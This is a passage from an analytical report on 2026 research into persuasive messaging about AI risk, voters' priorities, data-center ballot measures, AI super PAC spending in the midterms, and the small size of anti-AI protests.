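The content made a large difference, but the messenger made almost none. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI. This is encouraging for campaigners who can't get a famous professor to speak for them. But both messengers were relaying science and neither had an obvious interest in the answer, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a chief executive or an activist.

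The same experiment shows that beliefs are much easier to change than policy preferences. The negative texts lowered opinions of AI's environmental effect by 29.4 points, but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. Campaigners who measure only beliefs could therefore greatly overestimate how much their messages increase support for regulation.

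Tests of messages that cite experts' concern about extinction have had different results. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that experts were worried was the least effective at raising estimates of the risk. In Wilson's pilot, a text about experts' concerns produced the second-highest average increase in concern among the four texts. The AI Impacts argument may have failed because it gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction, while the median participant had already answered 11%. A typical reader who trusted the experts therefore had good reason to lower their estimate. Campaigners could easily make the same mistake, since 5% sounds alarming to anyone who had assumed the risk was zero.

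People can believe an AI executive's warning and still not trust the executive. In the spring of 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 Americans as they answered questions about AI aloud. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found that Musk's warnings about existential risk resonated with many of them, but that most didn't trust him to manage that risk. Several pointed out without prompting that he was building what he warned about. A campaign could quote him as evidence of danger, but would be unwise to present him as part of the solution.

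People's answers about Musk's chatbot also depended mostly on what they already thought of Musk. That may be why the executives' warnings worked for some of Engagious' groups and not others. But Engagious replaced the executives with an event instead of another speaker, so its tests don't show whether conservatives would have believed a general, a pastor or a Republican senator.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested politicians and religious leaders indirectly, by asking voters about quotations from five public figures without naming them. It was written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation that wants AI regulated. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60% agreement, compared with 44% for the Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man,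 38% for Altman's praise of faster scientific progress, and 35% for Sacks's call to cut red tape.

The investor Marc Andreessen did worst, as 32% agreed with his statement that developing AI is a moral obligation and 31% disagreed. Similarly, 35.6% of respondents to a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. The Pope's statement was easier to agree with because it called for moral discernment, which few people oppose, and didn't ask for a law.

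Removing the speakers' names was a good way to compare the wording of the messages, but it didn't show how the names would have affected responses. A Democrat, for example, might agree with Hawley's sentence until learning that he said it. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, the difference between the halves would have measured this messenger effect.

They did vary party in another experiment, which showed each voter a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support among their own party's voters by backing liability for harm to children. None of these studies compared an employee who resigns, like Jacob Coxon, with one who stays, like Evan Hubinger, or with an outside scientist. Because Coxon's post drew enormous attention, that comparison is the most useful messenger test that researchers have not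 yet run.

### What each test measured

The tests appear to conflict partly because they measured different outcomes.

| Test | People | Outcome | Comparison with people who saw no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Preference between messages | No |
| Engagious | Not given | Reactions in focus groups | No |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | Belief | Only the argument about music |
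| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Belief and priority | No |
| Wilson | 100 | Self-reported change in concern and policy support | No |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Belief, policy support and intention to learn more | Yes |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 | Anxiety and policy support | Yes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Belief, policy support and intended use of AI | Yes |

None of these results shows that anyone took action. The closest evidence is Johanna's finding that readers of both the frightening and the hopeful article were slightly more inclined to look up AI risks and talk about them in the next six months, but many people intend to do such things and forget.

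The results don't show that the changes lasted, either. An opinion that someone reports a minute after reading an article may fade within days. This matters most for policy support, which can shift even when people's underlying views do not. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between a local ban on data centers and data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, 38% chose the ban.

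### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would randomly assign people to receive no message, a message about jobs and children, a message about extinction, or Engagious' sequence from present harms to catastrophe. Every message would end with the same request, such as independent inspection of unreleased models, because different requests could themselves produce different responses.

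The researchers could randomise the messenger at the same time. Each message would come from a company employee who had resigned, a current chief executive, a university scientist or a politician from the reader's own party, so the researchers could test the effects of both message and messenger with the same participants. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, crosses three factors in this way. It assigns people to one of three video conditions, measures their support for AI regulation and records one real choice, whether they opt in to training in new skills.

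A study for a campaign should offer participants a real political choice, such as emailing their representative or giving part of their payment to a charity. A few days later, a random half would read the industry's reply. A month after the first message, everyone would answer again, starting with an open question about the country's most important problems, to test whether AI had become more salient.

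Such a test needs many people because few will act. The number required in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who act. If 4% of people would send the email without a message and 6% would after reading one, detecting the difference would take about 1,860 people per group. If the extinction message produced 6% and the jobs message 7%, detecting the difference would take about 9,500 per group, or 38,000 for all four groups. None of the tests above was nearly large enough.

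The cost is manageable. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, surveying 38,000 people once would cost about $60,000, if a panel could supply that many, and the second and third surveys would cost extra. Organisations with large mailing lists could run part of the test for almost nothing by sending different emails to random groups of subscribers, although subscribers are already interested.

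The researchers would also have to measure support for more than one policy, because the two camps want different policies. A message about children might win the most support for age limits without raising support for a pause, which would be a success for a child-safety campaign but not for MIRI. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy relies on a stronger effect, in which people who become active because of jobs or children also back controls on catastrophic risks. If the jobs message raised support for inspecting unreleased models as much as the extinction message did, campaigners could start with jobs and lose little. If it raised support only for retraining, they would need to mention extinction at some point, and results from the group that read the four-step sequence would show whether leaving it until later works.

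## Whether concern turns into political action

None of the message tests measured how people voted. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and elected a Congress after AI donors had spent $79 million on the campaigns. The industry lost almost all of the ballot measures. The congressional results are much harder to interpret because many other things could have affected them.

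### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

AI ranks near last when pollsters allow only one answer. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. In October's *New York Times*/Siena poll, AI and data centers together drew under 0.5%. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

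Far more people call AI a priority when they can rate several issues. In an AP-NORC poll from 8 to 12 October, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be among Congress's highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). As many said the same of investigating the Trump administration, while about eight in ten chose lowering the cost of living and seven in ten chose ending the war with Iran.

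These results are compatible. Since 80% of voters gave high priority to living costs and 40% to AI laws, at least 20% gave high priority to both. That is at least half of those who prioritized AI laws. Many of them would presumably name prices if they could give only one answer.

The polls show no jump after the alarm in September. The drop from 1% to under 0.5% means little because the two surveys asked different people different questions, but a large rise would probably have shown up. The AP-NORC figure could reflect a rise, but we would need earlier results for the same question to know.

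Politicians' attention to AI and data centers may have grown more than voters' has. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% named AI or data centers. By autumn, data centers were central to Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio.

Low salience also explains why a popular position may win few votes. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents in September preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Suppose a voter rates one candidate +4 on AI and −1 on everything else, and the opponent −4 on AI and +1 on everything else. If AI has weight w in her decision, the first candidate scores 4w − (1 − w) and the opponent scores the negative of that. She votes for the first candidate only if AI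 counts for more than a fifth of her decision (w > 0.2).

Many voters also don't know which party to support on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted on each of 13 subjects. More people answered "neither" on AI (49%) than on any other subject, while 26% chose Democrats and 19% chose Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in September's *New York Times*/Siena poll. Either party could still win these voters over, but in November many people who wanted stricter rules had no obvious way to vote for such rules.

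### Data centers on the ballot

A ballot measure avoids this difficulty because voters decide on a single subject and don't have to rank it against the price of groceries. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

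Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities, including Conneaut and Defiance, that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power. Five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so their results do not bind officials.

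Two thirds of the measures were in two states that each already have more than 200 data centers. Campaigners probably also put measures on the ballot where they expected to win. But opposition is strong elsewhere too. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll from October in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centers, and Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area.

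Voters who rejected data centers gave up the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that these projects can bring to a town. The harm to the industry is less certain, since some projects will move to another county and a temporary ban, such as New York's one-year moratorium, only delays them.

### Was it AI, electricity bills or land?

Trapnell reports worries about water, electricity, noise, the local grid and the amount of land data centers take up. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the economic effects of AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and has never worried about superintelligence could share nearly all of these concerns.

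The measures restrict data centers rather than AI itself. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data center that trains AI models and one that stores films for a streaming service. It also wouldn't stop a local accountant from losing their job to an AI model that runs in another state.

The best clue comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey, in which support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included safety standards for AI. Such standards don't reduce noise or bills, so the drop suggests that some opposition is about AI itself. Those who still chose a ban may have been thinking about bills, land or AI in general. The respondents were likely voters answering in the abstract, and people who live beside a proposed site may care more about noise.

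A similar comparison could measure how much energy costs matter. A pollster would describe the same proposed data center to everyone in a town, but tell a random half that the company had guaranteed household bills would not rise. The difference in opposition between the two halves would show how many people objected mainly to the cost. Politicians already make such offers. Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown was trying to unseat, sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need.

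People's reasons for opposing data centers matter to campaigners because a company can settle complaints about electricity bills with money. If most opponents would accept cheaper electricity, their alliance with people who fear superintelligence will end when a company offers it. People who object to what the data centers are for will be harder to satisfy.

### What the AI super PACs bought

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites figures from Tech Influence Watch showing that these committees put $79 million into contests for 68 seats in Congress. Most of it came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife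 Anna. Public First, which Anthropic and several of its leaders have supported, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that about 42% of this was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote a state AI safety law. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

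Leading the Future could call this a success, since the candidate it opposed lost even though the group's rival spent almost twice as much. But Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. So voters weren't choosing between strict and light regulation. The spending may have warned other politicians that they could be the next target, but they could equally see that Lasher took a similar position and won.

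After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data center construction. The committees may have reached the same conclusion, but they also had an ordinary reason to prefer safe seats, because donors who want a member of Congress to be grateful to them can be fairly sure that the candidate they back there will win.

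Backing candidates in safe seats also makes a committee's record look better. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). An AI committee that advertises its success rate should say how many of its candidates would have won anyway.

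### Did voters punish candidates with AI support?

The table covers 10 closely watched contests in which an AI group supported a candidate in the general election or an earlier primary. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, separate from the two large networks. One of its ads promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

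| Race | Candidate supported | Main AI backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data center group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
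| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |
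| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Lost |

Nine of the ten Republicans lost, whichever AI group supported them. Ricketts, the exception, faced an independent. The only Democrat in the table won with help from the network that wants light regulation. In Colorado's 8th district, the Democrat Manny Rutinel also won after Public First spent $600,000 against his Republican opponent. Each candidate's party alone would have predicted these results very well, and knowing which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements would hardly have helped.

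The whole country was moving towards the Democrats. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed them gaining seven Senate seats, and voters were unhappy about prices and the war. Republicans in Congress also tend to support data centers more than Democrats do. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that *Newsweek* scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers while Democrats averaged 1.97. A vote against a Republican was therefore often a vote against a supporter of data centers, whether or not the voter had thought about the issue.

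Donations also tend to go to candidates who are at risk of losing. Rouhandeh attributes the unusual amount spent on Graham to the AI industry's desperation to keep its allies in a hostile climate. If AI groups gave most to candidates who were already in trouble, we would expect those candidates to lose often even if no voter cared about the money.

South Carolina offers the strongest evidence that voters penalize candidates for supporting data centers. Darline Graham had entered the Senate in July to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". A group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement claiming that the data center industry was funding Graham's campaign to escape regulation. A poll published on 28 October showed a tie, and Andrews won by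 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that normally elects Republicans.

But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where there was very little AI money, and in Texas, where the outside spending that White describes came from cryptocurrency groups. Andrews campaigned on living costs, healthcare and the war as well as data centers. The nickname may have won her the election, or she might have won without it.

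In Ohio, Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Groups sceptical of AI spent more against Husted than against anyone else. But the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million on Husted's side, so voters who resented outside money had much more reason to object to crypto than to AI.

Wealthy donors in general also had a bad night. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, notes that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing in the count, so voters weren't simply punishing the rich at every opportunity.

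To estimate a penalty, researchers could compare Republicans with AI support to similar Republicans without it:

penalty = average loss of support with AI money − average loss of support without it

If the supported Republicans did 9 points worse than their party had done in the same seats at the previous election, and the other Republicans did 8 points worse, the estimated penalty would be 1 point. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups matched in the safety of the seat, the strength of the opponent and the amount of other spending. Even then, the candidates' enthusiasm for data centers might have caused the penalty, rather than the donations.

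November's results do show that AI money couldn't protect Republicans from the swing against their party. That could matter even without a penalty, because a committee's influence depends partly on frightening politicians. White argues that Fairshake's leverage relied on lawmakers' fear of defeat. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, so politicians who support strict rules can't assume it will leave them alone.

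### Why the crowds are small

Fear of AI has led few people to protest in the streets. The San Francisco protests drew fewer than 50 people, while the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence collected well over 100,000 signatures. Marching takes much more time than signing a statement, and sometimes costs a train fare.

Humans First's 142 protests in July were about data centers. The count measures how widely the organisation could find local hosts, not how many people came.

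In September, PauseAI demonstrated in Berlin a few days after the heads of the big AI companies had warned about superintelligence. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a German regional newspaper article, called it one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany. The article's headline was about why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets. One of the activists, 30-year-old Benjamin Schmidt, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. As a computer science student, he had thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that other people would deal with it if anyone was foolish enough to build it. He changed his mind about two years ago while studying AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins.

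Schmidt's earlier view describes a problem that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. A successful campaign benefits everyone, including those who stayed at home. A person who doubts that one more marcher will matter has little reason to go, even if they care a lot about the result. The problem is worse when the decision lies with a company in California or a government on another continent. A resident of a small Ohio town, by contrast, may know the council members and can vote on the data center directly.

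Telling people how many others are worried about AI may not make them more likely to march. In an experiment published in 2019, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some Hong Kong students how many of their fellow students planned to join an upcoming pro-democracy march. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt less needed. Hong Kong's marches were already large and carried legal risks, so people might respond differently to an AI protest with 50 participants. Still, the result gives organisers a reason not to rely on polls showing widespread concern to increase turnout.

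Daily use of AI may also discourage protest, perhaps mainly by making AI seem ordinary. A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't feel like something that could end civilisation. People who use ChatGPT may also feel hypocritical protesting against its maker, but this may matter less, since climate campaigners have recruited many people who drive cars.

Fear of extinction can bring out a crowd under the right conditions. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. They could join through churches, trade unions and peace groups that had existed for years. Campaigners against superintelligence have few comparable organisations. Nuclear weapons also had no everyday use for the protesters, whereas AI helps people with tasks such as homework.

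PauseAI's potential allies often have other goals. A farmer who marches against a data center may go home once the council rejects it, and a musician angry about AI copies of songs may be satisfied with payment. The coalition looks strongest while everyone is opposing the same data center, but PauseAI needs both the farmer and the musician to stay for a demand that neither came to support.

### What distrust and attachment do

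Campaigners can use distrust of AI companies. The advertisement against Graham relied on the idea that a company which pays for a campaign will want something in return. Viewers could accept that without understanding AI or believing in a catastrophe, so the argument can reach people who would never attend a talk on extinction.

However, distrust can't explain who takes part, because most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and almost none of them joined a protest. Someone who thinks all powerful people are corrupt may see no point in trying to influence them. The 49% who trust neither party on AI may include both potential activists and people who have given up on politics. A campaign has to give the second group some evidence that taking part can work. The example of a town that has just stopped a data center would do this better than another reason to dislike Musk or Altman.

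People's attachment to AI probably limits which measures they will support more than whether they will oppose the companies. Granville residents could ban a data center and still use chatbots. People would have to give up more under a pause, and heavy users of AI are already less willing than others to slow development. November's votes couldn't show where that limit lies, because every measure concerned buildings.

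Campaigners could use a future ballot to test whether concern about AI turns into political action. The advisory questions in Illinois show that a community can give an opinion on something it has no power to decide. A town could ask its voters whether governments should pause the development of more capable AI, even if this delayed some medical advances. The nuclear freeze movement used the same method in 1982 and won most of the state referendums it put to voters, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on building nuclear weapons for several more years.
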